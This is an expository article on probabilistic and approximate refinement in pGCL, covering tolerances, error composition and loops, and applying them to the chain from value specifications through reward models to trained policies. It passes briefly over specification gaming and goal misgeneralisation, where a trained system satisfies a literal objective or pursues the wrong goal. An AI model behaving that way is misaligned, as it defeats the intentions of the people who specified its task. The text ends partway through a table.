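# Probabilistic and approximate refinement: how errors accumulate from a specification to a reward model

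## Exact refinement and the ways a link can be loose

In stepwise refinement, a programmer turns a description of what a program must achieve into executable code through a chain of small transformations, each of which keeps every guarantee that held before it. Probabilistic and approximate refinement extend the method to programs that behave randomly, and to transformations that keep a guarantee only roughly or only most of the time. The subject began with ordinary software, but it also applies to machine learning, where people's intentions pass through several translations before a trained system acts on them.

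Back and von Wright (1997), in *Refinement Calculus*, trace the method to Edsger Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth. Ralph-Johan Back gave it a mathematical foundation, the refinement calculus, in his 1978 doctoral thesis, and Carroll Morgan and Joseph Morris developed it further from about 1987. A specification in the calculus is typically a pair of conditions on the program's variables, a precondition and a postcondition. A program satisfies the pair if, whenever it starts in a state where the precondition holds, it is certain to stop in a state where the postcondition holds.

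The central relation is written ⊑ and read "is refined by". In *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988), P ⊑ Q means that Q satisfies every specification that P satisfies, and possibly more. In one of the paper's examples, P halves a number if it is even and divides it by three if it is a multiple of three. P may do either for 6, and it fails for 7. Q halves even numbers and divides all others by three, dropping the remainder. Q refines P because it always halves 6, which P allows, and also returns a result for 7. P does not refine Q.

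Specifications are treated here as abstract programs that no computer can run, so a single order extends from the loosest description down to finished code. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) describes compiling AI models to hardware instructions as moving down that order, with each stage fixing details that the previous one left open.

### Why exact links lose nothing

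Two properties make long chains safe. One is transitivity, which means that if $S_0 \sqsubseteq S_1$ and $S_1 \sqsubseteq S_2$, then $S_0 \sqsubseteq S_2$. Applying this repeatedly along the chain gives $S_0 \sqsubseteq S_n$. For example, the specification "give the integer x any larger value" can be refined through three links, all built from examples and rules in Back and von Wright's book. The table lists the possible final values of x for each program when x starts at 5.

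| Program | What it does | Possible final values of x |
|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | sets x to any larger integer | 6, 7, 8, … |
| $S_1$ | adds 1 or adds 2, with the choice open | 6, 7 |
| $S_2$ | adds 2 | 7 |
| $S_3$ | adds 1, then adds 1 again | 7 |

The choice in $S_1$ is demonic, meaning that anyone who relies on the program has to assume the worst outcome. $S_1$ therefore guarantees only what is true of both 6 and 7. The link to $S_2$ resolves the choice, and the link to $S_3$ splits one assignment into two with the same joint effect. Each set of final values is contained in the previous one, so "x ends larger than it began" holds for $S_3$ without qualification. It would still hold after three hundred more links of this sort, because they introduce no error that could accumulate.

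Back and von Wright also prove that refinement is the weakest relation that preserves correctness, so any relation that allows more pairs of programs loses some guarantee. Describing a link as "almost a refinement" therefore admits a loss without giving its size, which the approximate theories are designed to measure.

The other property is monotonicity. If P ⊑ Q, then replacing P with Q inside a larger program refines the larger program too. Morgan and colleagues prove this for sequences of commands, branches and loops, and illustrate it with a search for the position i of a value v in a list known to contain v. They first replace the specification with a loop that runs while the entry at i differs from v, leaving two smaller specifications to implement. The one before the loop requires choosing i so that v occurs at i or later, and "set i to 0" satisfies it. The one inside the loop requires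 raising i while keeping that condition true, and "add 1 to i" satisfies it. The programmer can check each command separately, without proving the loop correct again.

A chain of exact refinements may never reach executable code. Suppose a developer wants to set x to 0, may change only x, and mistakenly decides that the last command will be "copy y into x". The command before it would then have to make y equal to 0 without changing y. No program can do that, and Morgan calls such a specification a miracle. The developer can't complete the program, but the chain contains no false guarantee.

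What a refinement preserves also depends on which specifications count. Back's *On the notion of correct refinement of programs* already made refinement depend on the chosen criterion of correctness. *Refinement orders for quantum programs* (Feng and Zhou, 2025) shows that, for quantum programs, an order based on yes-or-no properties is strictly weaker than one based on properties with values between 0 and 1. A program can therefore keep all of another's yes-or-no guarantees but have different probabilities. This can also happen with classical programs. A program that sets x to 0 or 1 with equal probability and one that sets x to 1 99% of the time and to 0 otherwise agree on everything that is *certain* to happen. pGCL, which adds probabilistic choice to Dijkstra's guarded command language, captures the difference by replacing conditions with numerical functions.

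### From a value specification to a policy

In machine learning, a comparable chain of five objects and four links leads from what people want to what a trained system does. A robot that fetches parcels in a warehouse can serve as an example.

- The value specification is a statement in ordinary language of what people care about: the robot should be quick and should hurt nobody.
- The formal specification puts this into mathematics, for instance "reach the depot, and never enter a square where a person stands".
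- The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, so that better behaviour earns a higher total.
- The learned reward model is an estimate of the reward function, usually a neural network that engineers fit to a sample of human judgments because nobody can score every situation by hand.
- The policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. Training produces it by searching for behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

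Other accounts divide the chain into fewer parts. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) contrasts an ideal specification, which the designer intended, with a design specification, which the designer implemented. Five objects are more convenient for tracking errors, since each translation can go wrong in its own way.

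The calculus is hardest to apply to the link from the value specification to the formal one. The value specification is not a mathematical object, so there is no statement of the form $S_0 \sqsubseteq S_1$ to prove. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes translating implicit preferences into an explicit function as an unsolved problem. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) gives a harder case, in which a user is confused about what some buttons do, and no reward function that the user would accept as correct would lead the agent to the desired outcome.

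One failure further down the chain is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification but misses the intended outcome. Another is goal misgeneralisation, which is a failure of the policy link alone. DeepMind (2022) uses the term for a system that keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, which can happen even after training with a correct specification.

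### Runs, horizons and distances

The reward function and the policy are both defined within a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting in an environment. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade, starts from this model. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and often a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a run $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ Each transition is one time step, and a run of $k$ time steps has horizon $k$. The starting state, the policy and the transition probabilities together fix a probability distribution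 over runs.

Exact links do occur in this setting. Engineers often add hints to a reward function because the real objective gives too little feedback, and *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recalls a theorem of 1999 by Ng and colleagues about when this is harmless. Let $\phi$ be any function on states, and add to the reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

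The extra terms cancel along a run. The discounted bonus contributes $+\gamma^{t+1}\phi(s_{t+1})$ at time step $t$ and $-\gamma^{t+1}\phi(s_{t+1})$ at time step $t+1$. If $\phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the extra terms over an endless run sum to $-\phi(s_0)$. That amount is the same for every policy that starts in $s_0$, so their ranking does not change. An engineer could apply a hundred such changes in a row and the best policy would stay the same.

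For a link that is not exact, one needs a measure of how far off it is. The usual measure for probability distributions is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions $p$ and $q$ give to any one event:

$$d_{TV}(p,q) = \max_A |p(A) - q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

The lecture slides *Coupling of Markov Chains* illustrate it with a deck of 52 cards. Someone shuffles the deck but leaves the ace of spades on top. The event "the ace of spades is on top" has probability 1 for this deck and 1/52 for a properly shuffled one. No other event has a larger difference in probability, so the distance is exactly 51/52, even though the other 51 cards are in perfectly random order.

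This distance is usefully strict. If two policies produce distributions over runs within 0.02 of each other, their probabilities of a collision differ by at most 0.02, as do their probabilities of any other event, including events nobody thought to list. Their averages on any score between 0 and 1 also differ by at most 0.02.

### Three kinds of looseness

Suppose now that the warehouse specification requires the probability of a collision during a shift to be at most 0.01. Chance and error can enter the next link in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

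The link may be an exact link about a probabilistic statement. The concrete controller then also collides with probability at most 0.01. The probability is part of the statement, and the link itself holds without exception. *Asynchronous Probabilistic Couplings in Higher-Order Separation Logic* (2023) uses a relation of this type: one program fragment refines another if, in every larger program around it, the probability of terminating is no higher than with the other fragment. (Termination is the behaviour being observed there, not a goal.) Inequalities between numbers are transitive, and the definition includes monotonicity because it covers every larger program, so such links chain as safely as those in the table above. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a programme in which a verifier checks an AI system against a safety specification using a mathematical model of the world.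 This programme also aims at quantitative guarantees. A proof that the probability of harm in the model is below some figure can be exact.

A link may instead hold within a tolerance ε, which is added to whatever the specification already allows. With ε = 0.005, the controller may collide with probability up to 0.015. A specification can also contain its own tolerance. Back and von Wright specify a square-root program by requiring a result $x'$ with $-e < x - x'^2 < e$. Because the precision $e$ is part of the specification, a program that meets this condition refines the specification exactly, and $e$ stays the same through any number of exact links.

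Finally, a link may hold with probability 1−δ, where δ is the failure probability. Here the uncertainty usually comes from how someone established the link, for instance from the random sample of human judgments behind a reward model. With δ = 0.005, the bound of 0.01 holds for at least 995 out of 1,000 samples on average, and for the rest the collision probability could be anything up to 1. Averaged over all samples, the chance of a collision is at most 0.995 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.01495, almost the same as the result for the tolerance. But a company trains on one sample and deploys one robot controller, and if that sample is bad, the controller's collision probability can exceed 0.015.

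*Error Credits* (2024) notes a similar division in earlier work on Rely, a language for programs on unreliable hardware, which separates the probability that a program executes correctly from the accuracy of its result. Many results in learning theory bound both, guaranteeing that the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1−δ.

### Do errors add, or do worse?

Error can grow along the chain, with the number of links $n$, and along a run, with the number of time steps $k$. The chain from values to a policy has four links, or somewhat more if one counts the stages of training separately. (*Take Goodhart Seriously* describes current general-purpose models as passing through several stages, each with a different objective and a penalty for straying far from the previous one.) ε-bisimulation sets a link's tolerance per time step. Because a single run of the finished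 policy may last for thousands of time steps, a tolerance of 0.001 per time step is a much weaker guarantee than a tolerance of 0.001 for the whole run.

Four links with a tolerance of 0.01 each produce a total error of at most 0.04 if transitivity and monotonicity have suitable replacements. The triangle inequality replaces transitivity: the distance from $S_0$ to $S_2$ is at most the distance from $S_0$ to $S_1$ plus the distance from $S_1$ to $S_2$. Replacing monotonicity requires a guarantee that the surrounding program, or the next link, never enlarges a difference it receives, and that guarantee often fails. For example, suppose a link computes the square root of 10,000 as 100.01 instead of 100. If the next link relies on the square of that result, it receives 10,002.0001, an error about two hundred times larger than the one the previous link introduced, so the sum of the tolerances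 no longer bounds the total error.

Reward functions can be just as sensitive. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a proxy reward that mixes the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$, which scores a state by the reward it can lead to later. Up to scaling and a constant, the proxy is $(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$, where β is the degree of conflation. People make this mistake whenever they reward a useful intermediate state as if it were the goal. In the paper's example environment, even slight conflation leads to severe misalignment, so a small tolerance on the reward function does not by itself usefully limit how badly the resulting policy can perform.

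## Refinement of probabilistic programs in pGCL

pGCL, the probabilistic Guarded Command Language, lets programmers prove exact statements about probabilities, such as that a program succeeds with probability at least 0.9. McIver and Morgan set out the theory of pGCL in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*.

The language has two kinds of choice. The program $P \;{}_p\oplus\; Q$ runs P with probability p and Q otherwise. The program $P \sqcap Q$ is the demonic choice between the two. Dexter Kozen's logic for random programs, from the early 1980s, had only the first kind. McIver and Morgan argue that without demonic choice programmers could not write an incomplete description, and so had no route from a specification to an implementation. With both kinds available, "flip a nearly fair coin" becomes a program:

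$$(c := \text{heads} \;{}_{0.49}\oplus\; c := \text{tails}) \;\sqcap\; (c := \text{heads} \;{}_{0.51}\oplus\; c := \text{tails}).$$

Any coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.49 and 0.51 fits this description, even if the probability changes from one flip to the next.

### Expectations and how to compute them

In the ordinary calculus, a postcondition is either true or false of a final state. pGCL instead uses an expectation, a function $f$ that gives every state a non-negative number. In probability theory "expectation" usually means an average, but here it means the function being averaged. McIver and Morgan explain the idea with a board game in which each square is a state, some squares have money on them, and the player keeps the money on the square where the program stops. The weakest pre-expectation $wp.P.f$ is the average winnings that $P$ guarantees from each starting square,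 assuming the worst at every demonic choice.

For a condition R, let $[R]$ be 1 in states where R holds and 0 elsewhere. Then $wp.P.[R]$ is the guaranteed probability that P makes R true. The table gives the rule for each construct, where $[\neg G]$ is 1 exactly when the condition $G$ is false.

| Program | What it does | $wp$ of the program for $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| skip | nothing | $f$ |
| abort | anything at all, or never stops | $0$ |
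| $x := E$ | gives x the value of E | $f$ with E in place of x |
| $P; Q$ | runs P, then Q | $wp.P.(wp.Q.f)$ |
| $P \;{}_p\oplus\; Q$ | runs P with probability p, otherwise Q | $p \cdot wp.P.f + (1-p) \cdot wp.Q.f$ |
| $P \sqcap Q$ | runs P or Q, with the choice open | the smaller of $wp.P.f$ and $wp.Q.f$ |
| while $G$ do $P$ | repeats P as long as $G$ holds | the least $X$ with $X = [G] \cdot wp.P.X + [\neg G] \cdot f$ |

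The calculation works backwards from the end of the program. In the book's example, a program sets x to −y with probability 1/3 and to y otherwise. The rules give the probability that x ends at zero or above as $\tfrac13[-y \ge 0] + \tfrac23[y \ge 0]$, which is 1/3 if y starts negative, 1 if it starts at 0 and 2/3 if it starts positive. If the probability of the minus sign is only known to lie between 1/3 and 3/4, the specification is a demonic choice between the two extremes, and the minimum in the table selects the lower of the two resulting probabilities. The guaranteed probability is still 1/3 for negative y, but it falls to 1/4 for positive y.

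The order of probabilistic and demonic choices affects what a program can guarantee. McIver and Morgan (2020), in *Correctness by Construction for Probabilistic Programs*, consider two coins, one that lands heads with probability p and one set by a demonic choice. If the demonic choice comes second, it can depend on how the random coin landed, so the guaranteed probability that the coins match is 0. If it comes first, it cannot depend on the random coin, and the guaranteed probability of a match is the smaller of p and 1−p. The rule for sequential composition gives both answers without separately tracking what information is available to each choice.

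In the last row of the table, a loop's pre-expectation appears on both sides of its equation, so several functions may solve it. The least solution is the limit, as n grows, of the values obtained by running the loop for at most n iterations and assigning 0 to unfinished runs. For example, a loop that flips a fair coin until it shows tails finishes within n iterations with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, which approaches 1. A loop that never stops has pre-expectation 0 for every post-expectation.

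### Exact refinement

Q refines P, written $P \sqsubseteq Q$, if

$$wp.P.f \le wp.Q.f$$

for every expectation $f$ and every starting state. Whatever numbers someone places on the final states, Q guarantees at least as high an average as P. The definition covers all expectations and not only those of the form $[R]$, because comparing the probabilities of events turns out to be too weak when a program also contains demonic choice.

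A program that picks −y or y with equal probability refines the one above, which picks −y with a probability between 1/3 and 3/4. Let A be the value of $f$ if the program picks −y, and B its value if the program picks y. The specification guarantees an expected value of at least the smaller of $\tfrac13A + \tfrac23B$ and $\tfrac34A + \tfrac14B$. The new program's expected value, $\tfrac12A + \tfrac12B$, is three fifths of the first plus two fifths of the second. This is a weighted average of the two, so it is never below the smaller one.

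The same argument shows that any probabilistic choice between two programs refines the demonic choice between them. *The Algebra of pGCL* proves this in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each inference. The paper also proves that refinement is transitive and that refining both sides of a demonic choice refines the whole. But some rules of the older calculus do not carry over. Meinicke and Hayes study action systems, which are programs made of actions that run repeatedly, and report that the standard forward simulation rule for comparing two such systems does not apply when the actions are probabilistic.

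Another theorem in *The Algebra of pGCL* explains why tolerances matter. A program that has no open choices and terminates with probability 1 is maximal, so its only refinements are programs equivalent to it. If a specification calls for heads with probability exactly 0.5, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.4999 does not refine it. McIver and Morgan remark that no perfectly fair coin exists in nature, so nobody could implement such a specification. They therefore put the tolerance into the specification, as in the nearly fair coin above. They would rather say that a coin refines one "within 5% of being fair" than that it refines a fair coin with probability 95%, so that refinement remains a relation that either holds or does not.

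### From "at least 0.9" to code

McIver and Morgan's 2020 paper derives a program that makes a choice with any given probability p, using only a fair coin. With a small addition at the start, their derivation leads from "succeed with probability at least 0.9" to code. Let x = 1 stand for success and x = 0 for failure. The specification is

$$S_0 = (x := 1 \;{}_{0.9}\oplus\; x := 0) \;\sqcap\; x := 1.$$

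The success probability can take any value from 0.9 to 1, depending on how the demonic choice is resolved. The guaranteed probability $wp.S_0.[x=1]$ is the minimum, 0.9.

The first link replaces the choice with its left side, $S_1 = (x := 1 \;{}_{0.9}\oplus\; x := 0)$. This is a refinement because the minimum of two numbers is never greater than either of them.

The second link brings in the coin. Since 0.9 is the average of 0.8 and 1, the program can flip a fair coin and then succeed with probability 0.8 on heads and with certainty on tails. For any expectation $f$,

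$$\tfrac12\big(0.8 f(1) + 0.2 f(0)\big) + \tfrac12 f(1) = 0.9 f(1) + 0.1 f(0),$$

which is exactly what $S_1$ gives. On tails the work is finished, and on heads the original problem remains with 0.8 in place of 0.9.

That suggests a loop, which is the third link. A variable p holds the success probability still to be achieved. Each iteration finds two numbers q and r whose average is p, then flips the coin to choose which becomes the new p. An iteration followed by "succeed with probability p" is equivalent to "succeed with probability p" alone, so any number of iterations can precede it, provided the loop terminates with probability 1. To ensure this, McIver and Morgan choose q and r so that at least one is 0 or 1, which gives each flip at least an even chance of ending the loop. Setting both q and r to p would also give the right average, but the loop would never end.

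After the loop p is either 0 or 1, so the fourth link replaces "succeed with probability p" by the assignment x := p. The fifth notices that x can do the job of p from the beginning, which leaves this program:

```
x := 0.9
while 0 < x < 1:
    if x ≤ 1/2:  q, r := 0, 2x
    else:        q, r := 2x - 1, 1
    flip a fair coin; x := q on heads, x := r on tails
```

As long as the loop continues, x goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and back to 0.8. Tails means success at the first three of these values, and heads means failure at 0.2 and 0.4. Adding up the successful runs gives

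$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac38\left(1 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{16^2} + \cdots\right) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac25 = 0.9,$$

and a run takes two flips on average. The derivation did not need this sum. Each link had its own proof, and none of those proofs depended on where the program came from or what would happen to it later.

The specification allowed a failure probability of up to 0.1, and the chain used that allowance only in the first link, which chose 0.9 from the permitted range. The other four links left every pre-expectation unchanged. A programmer who needed a fixed limit on running time could instead have used the allowance to write a program that flips four coins and fails only if all four show heads. That program succeeds with probability 15/16, or 0.9375, and it also refines $S_0$.

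Exact links can still change the resources a program uses. McIver and Morgan simulate a fair die with a general version of their loop, which takes four coin flips on average. One further exact link rearranges the flips and lowers the average to 11/3, the known optimum, while keeping the probability of each face at exactly 1/6.

The allowance for failure applies once to a whole chain of refinements, but a program may run the component more than once. If a larger program needs both of two separate runs of $S_0$ to succeed, its guaranteed probability of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This reduction comes from the abstract program, so it can be calculated before refinement begins, and refining $S_0$ to code does not add to it.

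### Refinement within a tolerance

Sometimes it is too late to put the tolerance into the specification. A designer may have proved a protocol correct for a perfectly fair coin, and the hardware then turns out to give heads 49% of the time. McIver and Morgan acknowledge that other researchers attach a number to the refinement relation itself, but they do not follow that path. A natural way to do it is to say that Q refines P within ε, written $P \sqsubseteq_\varepsilon Q$, if

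$$wp.P.f \le wp.Q.f + \varepsilon$$

for every starting state and every expectation $f$ with values between 0 and 1. The 49% coin refines the fair coin within 0.01, since the difference in averages is $0.01\,(f(\text{heads}) - f(\text{tails}))$, which is at most 0.01.

The limit on $f$ is essential because multiplying an expectation by a constant multiplies its pre-expectation by the same constant. Without the limit, scaling $f$ could make any difference between two programs arbitrarily large. If the values of $f$ go up to M instead of 1, the tolerance becomes Mε. For example, a tolerance of 0.01 on probabilities becomes a tolerance of £10 on the average payoff when the largest prize is £1,000.

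For two programs that terminate with probability 1 and have no demonic choice, the smallest possible ε is the total variation distance between their final distributions, maximized over starting states. The link that computed the square root of 10,000 as 100.01 instead of 100 has a tolerance of 1, the worst possible, because the condition "x is exactly 100" is certain for one program and impossible for the other. ε-refinement treats any two different states as completely different, however close their values, but it guarantees that no later program can enlarge the error.

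### Why sequences add errors instead of multiplying them

None of the additive rules that follow is a quotation of a published theorem. Each is a short derivation from McIver and Morgan's definitions.

Error bounds add along a chain of refinements. If $P \sqsubseteq_a Q$ and $Q \sqsubseteq_b R$, then $wp.P.f \le wp.Q.f + a \le wp.R.f + a + b$, so $R$ refines $P$ within $a + b$.

Sequential composition takes more work, because an error made by one part of the program passes through another part. The derivation relies on sublinearity, a property that McIver and Morgan prove for every pGCL program. For non-negative constants $c_0, c_1, c_2$,

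$$wp.P.(c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 \ominus c_0) \;\ge\; c_1\, wp.P.f_1 + c_2\, wp.P.f_2 \ominus c_0,$$

where $x \ominus y$ means x − y, or 0 if that would be negative. Setting $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0$ leaves a simple statement about the board game: if someone removes up to £c₀ from every square, the guaranteed average winnings fall by at most £c₀.

Suppose $P \sqsubseteq_a P'$ and $Q \sqsubseteq_b Q'$, and consider replacing P; Q by P′; Q′. Write $h = wp.Q.f$ and $g = wp.Q'.f$. Both lie between 0 and 1, because no pGCL program can guarantee an average above the largest prize. By assumption $h \le g + b$, and therefore $h \ominus b \le g$. A larger expectation has a larger pre-expectation, so

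$$wp.P'.g \;\ge\; wp.P'.(h \ominus b) \;\ge\; wp.P'.h - b \;\ge\; wp.P.h - a - b.$$

The middle inequality follows from sublinearity, and the last one uses the tolerance of the first link, so the new sequence refines the old one within a + b. Every pGCL program has a gain of at most 1 for errors measured this way. This bound also provides the replacement for monotonicity that approximate chains require. If a component runs once, refining it within ε adds at most ε to the surrounding program's error.

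Sublinearity also determines how two guarantees about the same program combine. If a program achieves X with probability at least p and Y with probability at least q, it achieves both with probability at least p + q − 1. For example, if it fails to achieve X at most 1% of the time and Y at most 2% of the time, it fails to achieve both together at most 3% of the time. McIver and Morgan show that this bound is the best possible without further information. A uniform choice among A, B and C avoids A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 2/3, and it avoids both with probability 1/3, which equals the bound.

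### Branches average or take the worst

Only one branch of a probabilistic choice runs. If P′ refines P within a and Q′ refines Q within b, then $P' \;{}_p\oplus\; Q'$ refines $P \;{}_p\oplus\; Q$ within $pa + (1-p)b$, by the weighted averages in the definition. A large error in a rarely used branch therefore adds little to the total. For example, a tolerance of 0.05 in a fallback routine that runs 1% of the time adds 0.0005. Changing the probability itself from p to p′ adds at most |p − p′|.

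The logic in *Error Credits* gives a program a budget of permitted error. Its rule for random sampling takes the expected value of that budget over the outcomes, just as $wp$ takes the expected value of a postcondition, so a proof can assign more of the budget to one outcome if it assigns less to another.

Demonic choice does not allow this averaging, because we cannot assume which branch runs. The smaller of $wp.P.f$ and $wp.Q.f$ can exceed the smaller of $wp.P'.f$ and $wp.Q'.f$ by as much as the larger of a and b, so the larger tolerance applies to the whole choice.

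Suppose the warehouse robot's replacement map-reading routine has a tolerance of 0.002. The robot then takes either the main corridor, where the replacement code has a tolerance of 0.001, or a detour, where the tolerance is 0.01. If the robot takes the corridor with probability 0.9, the total tolerance is 0.002 + 0.0009 + 0.001 = 0.0039. If the specification leaves the route open, the total is 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.012, about three times as much.

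### Loops multiply the tolerance

A loop runs its body many times, and each iteration can introduce a new error. Let L be a loop with body B, and let L′ be the same loop with a body B′ that refines B within ε. Write $d$ for the difference $wp.L.f - wp.L'.f$. In a state where the loop stops, both loops leave $f$ as it is and $d$ is 0. In any other state, the definitions give

$$d \;\le\; \varepsilon + (\text{the average of } d \text{ after one more iteration of } B).$$

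Applying the inequality repeatedly adds ε for each iteration the loop begins, for a total of εT over a whole run, where T is the expected number of iterations. The remainder after n iterations is at most the probability that the loop is still running. If T is finite, this probability goes to zero as n grows, so L′ refines L within εT.

The inequality holds if the stopping test stays the same, B′ is within ε of B in every state where the loop continues, and T, which depends on the starting state, is finite. If the body contains demonic choices, the inequality holds for at least one way of resolving them, so T has to be the largest expected number of iterations over all ways. The same argument with B′ in place of B gives the same result with the new loop's expected number of iterations, so one can use whichever number is smaller.

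In the coin program above, T is 2. Replacing the fair coin with one that lands tails 49% of the time gives the body a tolerance of 0.01, so the rule guarantees success with probability at least 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88. A direct calculation gives a success probability of about 0.8925. The rule overestimates the loss because it subtracts the full 0.01 for every flip, as if each flip decided between certain success and certain failure.

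In other cases the rule is almost exact. Suppose a loop keeps trying to send a message, and each attempt gets through with probability 0.01. The loop eventually succeeds with probability 1, after 100 attempts on average. In a new version, each attempt also has a probability of 0.001 of breaking the transmitter and ending the loop in failure. The tolerance on the body is 0.001, so the bound for the loop is 0.1. The new loop fails with probability 0.001/0.011, or about 0.091. The rule gives the same result when applied with the new loop's average of about 91 attempts. If an attempt gets through only once in a million times, the tolerance on the body is still 0.001, but the new loop fails with probability 0.999. Errors grow in the same way in systems that run for a long time.

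In some loops, the effects of earlier errors fade. *Approximations in Probabilistic Programs* (2019) deals with programs that sample from the long-run distribution of a Markov chain. Since a computer can't run the chain forever, a compiler replaces each sampling step with a finite number of iterations. The paper bounds the resulting error for a whole program, with one constant for each sampling step, if the chains are uniformly ergodic, meaning that they approach their long-run distribution at a guaranteed rate from every starting point. It also bounds the error when the program iterates an approximate version of the chain. pGCL's general loop rule can't use this convergence, since it assumes that an error persists until the loop ends.

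### Ying's refinement index

Ying (2003), in *Reasoning about probabilistic sequential programs in a probabilistic logic*, published a graded form of refinement that uses ratios instead of differences. His refinement index of P by Q is the smallest value of

$$\min\left(1, \frac{wp.Q.f}{wp.P.f}\right)$$

over all expectations and starting states. It equals 1 if Q refines P exactly. The 49% coin refines the fair coin with index 0.49/0.5 = 0.98. Ying interprets the index as a degree of belief that the refinement holds, but it does not describe a link that fails 2% of the time. The coin's guarantee is always at least 98% as large as the specification's.

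The next table compares his composition rules with the additive ones, for two links with tolerances a and b or indices r and s.

| Composition | Additive tolerance at most | Refinement index at least |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of two links | a + b | r × s |
| Sequence of two programs | a + b | r × s |
| Probabilistic choice | pa + (1−p)b | no rule in Ying's list |
| Demonic choice | the larger of a and b | the smaller of r and s |
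| Loop | ε × expected iterations | no rule in Ying's list |

For sequences, Ying requires a property called strong monotonicity. All pGCL programs have this property because it follows from ordinary monotonicity and the scaling property. The program notation he studies has no recursion, and therefore no loops.

Over a long chain, the index can still give a guarantee when the additive tolerance no longer does. If each of a hundred links has a tolerance of 0.01, the tolerances add up to 1, which guarantees nothing. A hundred indices of 0.99 multiply to about 0.37, so the final program keeps at least about 37% of every average that the specification guaranteed.

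The index is much more sensitive to rare outcomes than the tolerance is. Suppose a specification calls for outcome A with probability 0.999 and outcome B with probability 0.001, and the code always produces A. The code refines the specification within 0.001, but its index is 0, because a reward given only for B has a positive average under the specification and an average of 0 under the code. An index of r implies a tolerance of at most 1 − r, since the code loses at most a fraction 1 − r of an average reward that is at most 1. However, a small tolerance puts no lower bound on the index.

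## Preserving expectations and preserving safety probabilities

The warehouse specification limits the probability of a collision during a shift to 0.01. When a developer replaces one program with another, exact refinement in pGCL gives the strongest guarantee, because it never lowers any guaranteed average. The developer could instead promise to preserve one particular average, such as the number of parcels delivered, or only to keep the probability of one bad event, such as a collision, below a threshold.

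Exact refinement preserves any upper bound on the probability of a bad event. Let "safe" mean that no collision has happened. If $wp.P.[\text{safe}] \ge 0.99$ and Q refines P, then $wp.Q.[\text{safe}] \ge 0.99$ too, so Q collides with probability at most 0.01.

This argument works only for the probability of safety. $wp.P.[\text{collision}]$ is the lowest collision probability that the demonic choices allow, and refinement can raise it. For example, if P may collide with any probability from 0 to 0.01, a program that collides with probability exactly 0.01 refines P but raises the lowest probability from 0 to 0.01. Refinement never raises the highest collision probability, which is $1 - wp.P.[\text{safe}]$ for a program that always terminates.

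### What an average reveals about disasters

Preserving one average does not limit the probability of a disaster. Suppose controller A delivers 90 parcels in every shift and never collides. Controller B delivers 100 parcels in nine shifts out of ten, but in the tenth it hits someone before delivering anything. Both average 90 parcels per shift, but their collision probabilities are 0 and 0.1. If B delivered 101 parcels in its good shifts, its average would be higher than A's. This affects the chain from values to a policy, because training searches for a policy with a high expected reward, which is a single average.

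Markov's inequality recovers part of the safety promise. For a quantity X that is never negative and any c > 0,

$$\Pr(X \ge c) \le \frac{\text{average of } X}{c}.$$

The proof is that X is at least c when the event happens and at least 0 otherwise, so its average is at least c times the probability of the event. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (McIver, Morgan, Kaminski and colleagues, 2017) uses the same step inside pGCL, where it needs only monotonicity and the scaling property.

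Let X be the number of parcels by which a shift falls short of 100. Both controllers have an average shortfall of 10, and B's tenth shift has a shortfall of 100, so the inequality bounds the probability of such a shift by 0.1. B reaches this bound, so the average alone can't give a tighter one.

A designer can get a stronger bound by assigning a larger loss to each collision. If a collision counts as a loss of 10,000 parcels, any controller with an average loss of at most 10 collides in at most one shift in a thousand. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁶ would require a loss of ten million parcels per collision. The loss must also never be negative, which in practice means capping the credit for good shifts. Without a cap, extra deliveries on ordinary days can offset the loss from a collision. The inequality also gives no bound on collisions that the score doesn't record, such as one that injures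 someone out of range of the robot's sensors.

### Why thresholds do not compose

A more cautious developer might compare the guaranteed probability of every event under the old and new programs. Without demonic choice, this is enough, because the average of any expectation is the sum of its values weighted by the probabilities of the final states. Two programs that give every event the same probability therefore give every expectation the same average.

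With demonic choice the method fails, as Morgan, McIver and Sanders (1999), in *Probably Hoare?*, show with a pair of small programs. Suppose a robot picks one of three routes, a, b or c. With the outcomes renamed, the programs are

$$P_1 = (a \;{}_{1/2}\oplus\; c) \sqcap b, \qquad P_2 = P_1 \sqcap (a \;{}_{1/2}\oplus\; b) \sqcap (b \;{}_{1/2}\oplus\; c).$$

The table gives the probability of each event under each way of resolving the demonic choice. $P_1$ allows only the first two ways, and $P_2$ allows all four.

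| Event | a or c, evenly | b | a or b, evenly | b or c, evenly | Guaranteed by $P_1$ | Guaranteed by $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| c | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| a or b | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| a or c | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| b or c | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

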